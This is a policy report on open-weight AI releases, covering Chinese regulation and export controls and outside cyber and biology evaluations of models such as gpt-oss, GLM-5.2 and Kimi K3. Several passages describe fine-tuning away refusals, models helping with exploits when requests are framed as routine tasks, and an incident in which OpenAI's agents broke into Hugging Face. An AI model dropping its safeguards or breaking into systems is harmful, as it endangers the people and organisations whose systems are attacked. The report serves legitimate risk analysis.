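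The Kimi K2 licence required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size as 2.8 trillion weights in a 1.56-terabyte download. The K3 licence is stricter. Companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot if they and their affiliates have more than $20 million of revenue in any 12 months. Exploring ChatGPT, citing Reuters, says Moonshot was seeking up to 30 per cent of the revenue in some of these deals, and that the Chinese IT provider Chinasoft International had already disclosed one.

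Interconnected attributes the new terms to the cost of training such a large model and Moonshot's plans to go public. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Chinese leaders encourage open source, but that doesn't explain why Moonshot started charging hosts. Charging them is also risky while Washington considers restricting Chinese models, because the US government could forbid a contract with an American host more easily than it could stop downloads.

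### What openness is worth near the frontier

Publishing a model's weights can attract users and researchers, improve the developer's reputation, and reduce the number of people the developer has to serve. The value of each benefit changes as the model approaches the frontier.

Adoption is the easiest to measure. Alibaba reports more than 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivative models for its Qwen family, according to eWeek. Programmers who build on a free model may later buy services from its developer. But few of them can run a model with trillions of weights, so most use it through a hosting company, which then gets the customer relationship and much of the money. That gives developers of very large models more reason to charge hosts.

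Openness can attract researchers who want outsiders to see and use their work. This advantage probably matters less near the frontier, where researchers also want enough computing power to train the strongest models, and companies compete for them with very high pay. Meta spent billions of dollars on recruiting while moving towards closed models.

A good open model also improves its developer's reputation, since anyone can test it. The last Llama models had a lukewarm reception, so Meta would have gained less from publishing more of them than from offering the most capable American open-weight model. Developers get more praise for open models near the frontier, but also more blame if someone uses one in a serious attack.

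Larger models need more chips for each user, so it becomes more valuable, especially to a start-up, to publish a model and let other companies host it. But publishing also gives up more sales as models improve, because customers pay much more for a model that can do work no free model can. A company with plenty of servers and a clear lead has the strongest commercial reason to stay closed, while a company that lacks either has less to lose by publishing. Commercial motives could lead developers to keep frontier models closed and release weaker ones even if nobody worried about misuse.

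### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI tested for dangerous capabilities before it published two open-weight models in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to reach the company's High threshold in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

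OpenAI's researchers answered the first question by attacking their own model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed the attacker was a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a similar model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for obeying unsafe requests. The model then refused almost none of these requests and kept its general abilities.

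For biology, they then trained the model to search the web as it reasoned, using specialist questions and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. They tested whether it knew practical details that experts rarely write down, and whether it could find mistakes in protocols, work out why experiments had failed, and answer long questions about creating a biological threat. On the long questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of 20 per cent. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at debugging protocols.

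For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, then tested it on harder challenges and on five simulated networks. The training made little difference. No model they tested, including OpenAI's closed o3, completed any of the networks without hints. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker might manage that many attempts offline but could hardly make them unnoticed on a live system.

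OpenAI used o3 for comparison because it had already judged o3 to be below High. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on practical biological knowledge but did worse on the other biology tests and in cybersecurity. On four further biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High.

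To answer the second question, the researchers compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most biology tests, at least one of these models already scored as well as the released gpt-oss, or nearly as well. The fine-tuned version of gpt-oss generally scored higher, but the researchers had not fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much the release added to what open models could already do.

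The tests were more demanding than measuring how often a model refuses. A better-equipped attacker might still have achieved more, because the training data included no real zero-days and the model had only basic tools. Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, since small increases add up.

The release probably cost OpenAI little revenue, since gpt-oss was generally weaker than the models it already sold. A purely commercial developer might have made the same choice. But OpenAI had set a limit that gpt-oss could have exceeded and that OpenAI's later models would exceed. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical, is well past High even without fine-tuning by an attacker.

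### Telling safety from commerce

Licence terms are one clue to a developer's motives. Alibaba and Moonshot restrict large companies that would compete with them for customers, but someone planning an attack can download their models without paying or having their identity checked. A developer trying to prevent misuse would restrict dangerous users whatever their revenue, and would probably not publish the weights at all if it thought the danger was serious.

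The timing of a release can also suggest the developer's motive. A developer protecting its sales would likely publish a model when it has a better one to sell or when a rival's open model is taking its customers, while one worried about danger would likely wait for new tests or better safeguards. Alibaba's timing fits the commercial explanation. Meta's is less clear, because the company described both extra safety training and competition with China.

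If a developer kept a model closed after a rival had published an equally capable one, that would be especially useful evidence about its motives, because the closed model would already be losing its commercial value.

Meta may provide a clearer test of whether security or business reasons decide openness. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that the company's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. If the board stopped Meta from publishing a model that the company wanted to give away, fear of losing sales could not explain the decision. If Meta publishes Muse Wonder as soon as a better model is on sale, without new safeguards and before any comparable open model exists, security was probably not the main reason for keeping it closed.

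## What triggers China's domestic rules for released models

China's AI rules did not require Alibaba and Moonshot to show that a model was safe to publish, so the companies could decide largely for business reasons whether to publish their strongest models. China regulates generative AI closely, but its rules apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China, and the most demanding ones apply when that service could influence public opinion. None of the rules in force applies because a model has reached a set level of capability.

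| Measure | Binding? | What it applies to | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment provisions (2018) | Yes | Online services that could shape opinion or mobilise people | None |
| Interim Measures for generative AI (2023) | Yes | Generative AI services for the mainland public | None |
| National safety standard (November 2025) | Recommended, but used in filing | The same services | None, only a pass rate for acceptable content |
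| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | No | AI risks in general | None, though "level of intelligence" is a factor in grading risk |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (January 2026) | Yes | Network security, with a new article on AI | None |
| Legislation promised in November 2026 | Not yet law | AI from development to deployment | None announced |

### What a company must do before it launches a service

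Seven government bodies issued the Interim Measures in July 2023, effective 15 August. According to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so a laboratory can train a model of any ability without coming under the measures.

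Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that an earlier draft of the rules would have required the assessment for every public generative AI service. The final version kept it only for services that might influence opinion.

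China defined such services in 2018, before chatbots were common. *Provisions on the Security Assessment of Internet-based Information Services*, translated by Sabio, lists forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos, livestreams and any other service through which people can express opinions or organise. The assessment covers whether the company verifies users' identities, keeps logs, stops illegal information from spreading and can help the police and state security agencies. The company may assess itself or hire someone else to do it, but it must submit a report before launch. Officials review the report and can inspect the company, but they do not have to check whether the technology could help someone write an exploit or make a pathogen.

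For generative AI, filing also involves testing the model's answers. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document from 2024, called for providers to submit a safety assessment when they filed. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) translates the standard, which lists 31 risks, including subversion, separatism, pornography, discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. At least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers must be free of these risks.

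The provider needs at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss them.

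These tests measure how often a model gives unacceptable answers, not how much damage it could do. A model that gives 50 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 passes that test even if it can break into a bank's computer systems, while a weaker model that gives 150 fails. The list of unacceptable content includes promoting terrorism and endangering national security, which an official could interpret to cover instructions for an attack, but it has no separate item for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* notes that an earlier draft of the requirements mainly aimed to prevent content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

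### How the rules treat published weights

The Interim Measures never mention model weights. Whether they apply depends on what someone does with a model:

- A developer that offers its model to the mainland public through an app or API is a service provider and must comply.
- A company that downloads someone else's weights and builds a public service in mainland China is also a provider and has the same duties.
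- A company or university that uses downloaded weights only for its own work is exempt.
- A developer that uploads weights and offers no service in mainland China does not appear to need an assessment or filing under the measures, because it is not using the model to generate content for the public there.

The last case is an interpretation of the wording, since the measures don't explicitly exempt open-weight models. The law firm Han Kun (2023) explains that under China's related rules on "deep synthesis", which cover AI-generated media, companies that supply a service's underlying model or algorithm must file as technical supporters. A developer that helps a Chinese company run its model could therefore have to file even without its own app. This duty also depends on the model's role in a service rather than on how dangerous the model is.

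Most large Chinese developers offer a hosted service as well as weights, so their models have to meet the content rules anyway. The weights they publish therefore already have some political restrictions trained in. But once someone downloads the model, much of the system for enforcing those restrictions stops working. For example, although the national standard requires activation through official channels, keyword filters and regular updates for models that run on users' devices, a person running a downloaded file can ignore all three.

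Even without a specific rule, the government could stop a release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing can prevent a Chinese company from publishing weights "through legal or other means". If he is right, officials have at least tolerated any release that goes ahead, although they may not have tested the model.

### Guidance and proposals for more dangerous models

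The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration released in September 2025, focuses much more on dangerous capabilities. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. The framework warns that flaws in a published model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can use such a model to train malicious ones. It also discusses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the loss of human control over AI.

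The framework's remedies are less developed than its warnings. It recommends stronger assessment of how flaws spread for open-weight models, and keeping sensitive material out of the training data to address weapons risks. It suggests emergency shut-off mechanisms for loss of control. It grades risk by a system's level of intelligence, use and scale of use. "Level of intelligence" could become a capability threshold, but the framework doesn't specify what a model must be able to do before a developer has to withhold it.

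This guidance may still affect later rules. Sheehan and Singer note that, ten days after the framework appeared, China's standards body began recruiting organisations to draft a formal grading standard. They also think China turns such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. In China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the new emphasis on keeping AI under human control a "major leap".

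China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The law is binding, but this article sets aims for the government and doesn't specify which abilities developers must test for or which models they must withhold.

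Newer proposals for particular products still focus on public services. The draft measures on humanlike AI services described in Huanqiu's notice (2025) cover products that simulate a personality and interact emotionally with users, but only when a company offers them to the mainland public.

The legislation promised in November 2026 could be broader. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that officials plan safety standards for AI's whole life cycle and a law covering technical resources and important applications. Unlike the 2023 measures, rules on development could apply to a model before anyone offers it as a service. But officials gave no timetable and have not said whether the rules will restrict published weights.

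Chinese scholars have made more specific proposals. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a three-tier plan that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Developers would file ordinary open-source technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers generally could not publish technology central to national security.

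Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone make parts of a chemical or biological weapon or find flaws in computer systems. This would be an absolute capability threshold. If regulators applied the part about computer systems literally, the list would cover most strong coding models, including several that Chinese companies have already published.

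### What the tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 found

DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 all came out as open-weight models in 2026, and Beijing blocked none of them. Outside tests show how dangerous GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were, which determines how much can be inferred from Beijing's decision to allow them.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, with hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On ExploitBench, where a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in V8 into the most powerful exploits it can, GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent of the available points, compared with 57 per cent for Mythos Preview with its external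 safeguards switched off.

The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of them and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it.

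CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used published jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten exploit-building tasks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested. The wording of the requests may explain much of the difference, since GLM-5.2 often refuses users who announce an attack but will help those who present the same work as an ordinary technical task. Someone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether, so these tests probably understate how easily people could misuse the model.

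CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights. They used ExploitBench and a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a model that already has initial access must complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports these results, and the first American figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

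| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| V8 flaws that gave the model full control | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | – | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3's one complete attack shows that it can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network without human guidance. If it succeeds one time in ten and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But one complete attack is too little evidence to establish the success rate, and the simulated network had no defenders to notice failed attempts. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

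The two institutes published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights, so Chinese officials could have read them and intervened. They did not, but this is only weak evidence that Beijing has no threshold in mind, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were both much less capable than the American models that had alarmed Washington. Officials might still stop a stronger model.

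### Whether fear of dissent could close China's models

Webster considers four developments that might lead Beijing to restrict open-weight models. The first is that dissidents might use the models to evade state controls and organise. He thinks this is unlikely to cause a clampdown, because anyone who wants to reach a large audience in China must use platforms that verify identities and monitor posts, and because the strongest models can need hardware worth millions of dollars.

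The hardware point is less convincing than the one about platforms. A dissident who wants to write leaflets or get around a filter doesn't need a frontier model. Many smaller models run on ordinary computers, and users can fine-tune away political refusals. If officials feared this use most, they would have reason to restrict small models first. Chen's plan instead leaves ordinary models in the least restricted tier and limits the strongest.

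Political control is still the main purpose of China's existing rules. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes how the government increasingly builds political requirements into AI systems. But officials can enforce those requirements on public services without banning model downloads. Concern about dissent therefore explains what the current rules control better than it predicts a ban on publishing powerful models.

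### Whether cyber threats could change the policy

Webster thinks cyberattacks could change Beijing's mind, especially if a Chinese model caused a disaster that damaged China's reputation. But he argues that a capable model alone isn't a serious new threat, because an attacker also needs skill, computing power and a reason to attack China. Hostile states with all three could already do great harm.

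An engineer at Zhipu (also called Z.ai) made a similar argument to Cheung and Wang. In his view, most people lack the computers to use the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which has the computers, already has better models. This makes sense for large campaigns, but smaller attacks may be cheap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Criminals can rent a model without buying the hardware, although a careful host might detect them.

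GLM-5.3 was a further test of what Beijing would tolerate. On 14 August, Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners would have access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, and admitted that it could not control how people used the weights after release.

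In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also reports that the model narrowly beat Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but remained far behind both at exploiting them. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score is close to the 57 per cent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though the two tests may have used different settings. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, was therefore preparing to publish a model with roughly the hacking ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April.

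The delay shows that greater capability can affect a Chinese developer's release decision. It is weaker evidence about the government's role, because Z.ai presented the delay as its own decision. Officials may have pressed the company privately, but a fixed two-week delay is much milder than a ban. The Commerce Ministry had already discussed export limits on advanced models with Z.ai and other developers in July, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US research group.

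Better hacking models also give Beijing a reason to keep releases open. FDD reports that Chinese cybersecurity firms close to the state had called for domestic models as capable as Mythos. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers promote open weights partly because security teams can inspect and adapt them for defence. These developers gained a good example when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after the attack by OpenAI's agents. A major attack on China with a Chinese model would test the policy of open release more than another high benchmark score would.

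### Whether biological risk could change it

Webster's third possibility is that someone shows, preferably in a laboratory, that a model can help create a dangerous pathogen or chemical weapon. This could alarm leaders more than a benchmark result would. But he points out that they could respond by requiring better safeguards, such as removing dangerous information from the training data or training models to refuse.

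Trained refusals would do little to protect a model whose weights are public. Leaving dangerous information out of the training data protects it for longer, because someone who downloads the model must then find the information and train the model on it. OpenAI's researchers did something similar when they added specialist biology data to test gpt-oss.

Framework 2.0 already recommends leaving sensitive weapons information out of training data, so Beijing has a remedy short of a ban. But officials can learn little from the content tests used for filing about whether developers follow that advice. A frightening demonstration could therefore lead first to compulsory biological tests, with a ban only for models that fail. Huang's proposal would go further and bar publication of any model whose weights could help someone make such weapons.

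### How much warning a follower gets

China may also be able to wait because American developers usually reach new abilities first. Webster reports that several Chinese experts expect Americans to face extraordinary dangers before China does, which would give Beijing time to stop a release or require a specific safeguard. He estimates that the best Chinese open-weight models trail the leading American models by roughly six months.

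The gap between open-weight and closed models may be shorter for hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 separate security tasks and on simulated networks, and compared them with earlier closed models. The two models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

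Four months is very little time to write a new rule. China's 2023 measures took about that long to go from first draft in April to taking effect in August, and officials had started work before the draft appeared. Webster's remark about "other means" implies that officials could act faster by calling a developer, but this would work only before the developer published the weights.

Anthropic and OpenAI discovered problems in models they still controlled, so their experience is an imperfect guide to the dangers of open-weight models. The first serious misuse of a Chinese model's published weights could look quite different from anything Americans have seen.

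Beijing did not stop Moonshot from uploading Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, although it was already public knowledge that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. This was an early test of whether an American incident would make Beijing more cautious, and it suggests that one alarming incident abroad isn't enough to end open releases. It doesn't refute the idea that China watches for American incidents, because officials may have blamed OpenAI's test environments instead of the models' abilities.

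Webster also questions why outsiders expect a clampdown. He compares this expectation to American scholars' long habit of asking why China had not become democratic as it grew richer. Beijing has good reasons to continue supporting openness because it benefits from it. Cheung and Wang explain that published models help Chinese chipmakers improve their products and let government and military users work offline on secret data. The models also spread Chinese technology abroad when American export controls limit the supply of chips. However, Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) warned that the government's support for open-weight models was not guaranteed to continue.

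### What Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* essay changed

China's leader, Xi Jinping, addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, ten days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this line as a promise to keep publishing models whatever the risk. Webster disagrees, because in the second of his four points Xi called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Xi also urged better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source dates from a 2017 development plan, written before anyone was publishing large language models.

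Much stronger language appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (2026), in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others thought it might be only the journal's view.

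The two statements agree more than these quotations suggest. Qing Yuan cites Xi's four points as the basis for China's response, and criticises countries that impose export controls unilaterally. The essay warns that criminals use open-source tools to mass-produce false content, but it also regrets that rivalry between states has held back cooperation on sharing open-source technology. It doesn't call for slower development, and a government could accept everything in it and still let its companies publish weights.

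Xi's speech matters more than an ordinary article because officials treat a leader's words as guidance when they write rules. But neither the speech nor the essay specifies which tests a company must run or which results would prevent a release. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk in both rhetoric and practice. The speech and essay show that official rhetoric about risk has since become more serious. The promised legislation could turn that concern into a rule by requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities before they publish weights. For now, a company's duties still depend mainly on whether it offers a service to the mainland public.

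## China's proposed export controls on AI models

China's domestic filing rules cover services for the mainland public, so they place few limits on what a Chinese company may send abroad. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls that would add such limits. Unlike the domestic rules, the draft includes a threshold based partly on capability, but it would make publishing a powerful model easier than giving a private copy to one foreign customer.

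### The talks of June and July

According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, Chinese officials and AI companies began closed-door talks in June about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. The Commerce Ministry led the talks, which included the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai).

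Reuters reported the talks on 7 July, a week after Washington lifted its own controls on Anthropic's models. According to a later Reuters story, carried by AsiaOne as *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the possible restrictions extended to models the companies had not yet released. FDD reports that officials also discussed harsher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models.

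The Financial Times then reported more details, which TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarises. Officials were considering whether to stop foreign users from downloading the weights of the strongest models while still letting them use those models online. Most of the ideas in that report reappeared in October, some in a much weaker form.

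| Idea reported in July | October draft |
|---|---|
| Stop foreigners from downloading the strongest models | Automatic licences for new open releases |
| Keep online access | Online access left outside the controls |
| Limit transfers of training data abroad | Controls on models trained on sensitive Chinese data |
| Bar foreign companies such as TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese designs | Controls on chip design technology, but easier licensing for manufacture abroad |
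| Watch foreign takeovers more closely | Registration when a technology's owner or controller becomes foreign |

### Where the three tiers came from

Some accounts of the talks include a graded system, in which developers would file ordinary models, submit stronger ones to a security review, and keep the most sensitive from publication or foreign use. The three-tier version came from legal scholars. Chen Bing presented it in May at a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court, which does not write export rules. Gradient Flow also distinguishes the ministry's meetings from "one unofficial proposal from a legal scholar roundtable".

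FDD, however, lists simple licensing for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones among the controls the ministry discussed. Officials may well have considered some kind of grading, an obvious way to regulate models of very different ability. But there is no good evidence that they proposed Chen's three tiers. The most important difference between his plan and the October draft is that his plan would restrict publication of the strongest models, while the draft offers a quick licence to developers who want to publish even the largest.

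### What the October draft covers

In *Announcement No. 48* (2026), published on 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, in the areas of large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Another 12 concern solar power and five concern biomedicine.

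Companies may not export a prohibited technology under any circumstances, as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains in its notes on the previous version. They may export a restricted one with a licence. Of the 40 additions, 14 are prohibited and 26 restricted. The main AI items are:

| Subject | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive category, and offered as a service | Models trained on "important data", or above any one of three size and capability thresholds |
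| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above set levels of planning, teamwork or tool use |
| Hacking | AI-driven creation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities |
| Chips and clusters | – | Chip design at 14 nanometres or below, and technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

A large model crosses the threshold if its training used at least 10²⁶ operations, it has at least 2 trillion weights, or it ranks in the world's top ten. The annex, as quoted in Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), bases this ranking on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

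The first two conditions measure a model's size and training compute, not its capabilities, and a model can meet one without meeting the other. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. For example, a model might have 2 trillion weights but use 50 billion at a time. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the limit, but the model would still be restricted because of its number of weights. A smaller model could be better at hacking and still fall below both limits.

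The top-ten condition depends on a model's capability relative to other models. A model that ranks eighth in October may rank twentieth by spring, and would then no longer meet the condition even though its capabilities had not changed. If American companies held all ten places, China's best model could fail to meet it, however dangerous that model was. The condition is a sensible way to identify technology that gives China a competitive advantage, but it is poorly suited to finding models that could cause severe harm.

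The hacking items are closer to a threshold for dangerous capability, but it is unclear whether they cover only specialised tools or also general models that can do the same work. If they cover general models, the item on finding vulnerabilities could apply to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai deliberately trained for that purpose.

Some of the agent thresholds are surprisingly low. According to Rong (2026), in *No Getting Away: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, one covers agents that can break a task into at least 20 steps with 80 per cent accuracy and complete each step 90 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, an agent at that level would complete all 20 about 12 per cent of the time. Rong thinks ordinary office agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu might meet this threshold.

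### One model, three routes abroad

Suppose a Chinese developer has finished but not yet published a model with 2.8 trillion weights, the same size as Kimi K3. The model contains no core or important data, but it is restricted because it has more than 2 trillion weights.

A developer would not need a licence under the proposed export controls to sell customers in other countries access to a model through an API. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. According to Xinhua's account of the ministry's explanation, services such as APIs, apps, websites and online software fall outside the controls.

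If a Singaporean bank wants the model on its own servers, perhaps to keep its customers' data private, the developer must give the bank a copy of the weights. This is overseas "local deployment" and requires a licence. If the developer puts the model on its own cloud servers in Singapore, it can use an automatic licence, because the ministry considers the risk easier to control.

If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, it can also use an automatic licence, which the ministry says it will issue almost as soon as a company applies. After publication, the technology is in the public domain and outside the controls. The bank can then download the model and run it on its own servers, whereas the developer would have needed an ordinary licence to supply the model to the bank privately.

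| Route abroad | Model below every threshold | Restricted model | Prohibited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| API, app or website | Free | Outside the controls | Unclear |
| Developer's own cloud abroad | Free | Automatic licence | Banned |
| Foreign customer's servers | Free | Ordinary licence | Banned |
| Public download | Free | Automatic licence | Apparently banned |

A model's capability can determine which column it is in, but what a restricted model's developer has to do depends on how they provide the model abroad. The ministry's explanation exempts hosted access only for restricted models, so the API entry for prohibited models is unclear.

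The exemption for published technology also covers the strongest models already available. Rong applies the thresholds to several models. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion weights, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft would have little effect on these three because their developers have already published them. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds 2 trillion weights, but it is closed, so the exemption does not apply.

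The American Diffusion Rule of 2025 had a similar weakness, because it also made publishing a model easier than sharing it privately. But it did not restrict publication, whereas China's draft treats a new open release as an export that needs a licence, even if an automatic one. This would give Beijing a formal opportunity to intervene before the weights became public. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) also distinguishes between models that are already open and those that developers open in future.

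### Registration before the rules take effect

The proposed licences are not yet in force, but one duty began on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. The duty includes exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. It applies when:

- a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad
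- a company licenses technology in China for use abroad
- the owner or controller of technology in China becomes a foreign entity
- the ministry specifically tells a company to register

The company must name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the value of the deal. It must also decide for itself whether the technology is on the list. The ministry says it wants to learn what companies are exporting and guard against possible risks. Registration is not a licence, and the announcement does not describe a safety test that a model must pass.

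DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered within a week. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster as saying the two companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which makes registration sound like a permit. According to Token Runner, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange only that it had completed registration for the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. MiniMax's statement shows that at least one developer thought publishing weights required registration.

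The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. They do not appear to have published a final list by early December, so the thresholds could still change.

Meanwhile, Chinese developers have continued to publish very large models. On 21 November 2026, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, reported in *Domestic Large Models Lead the Global Open-Source Ecosystem* that Moonshot had recently released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called the world's largest open model. The newspaper presented the release as a national success and cited government figures showing more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models.

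### Why Beijing wants the controls

The ministry's main public reason is that criminals or hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, defence systems and government networks. Reuters, in the AsiaOne story, adds that the hacking ability of models such as Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing. This concern explains the hacking items well, but not the licensing rules. A regulator mainly worried about misuse would be stricter about publication, yet a developer can get an automatic licence to publish a restricted model to the whole world and needs an ordinary one to install it at a single bank.

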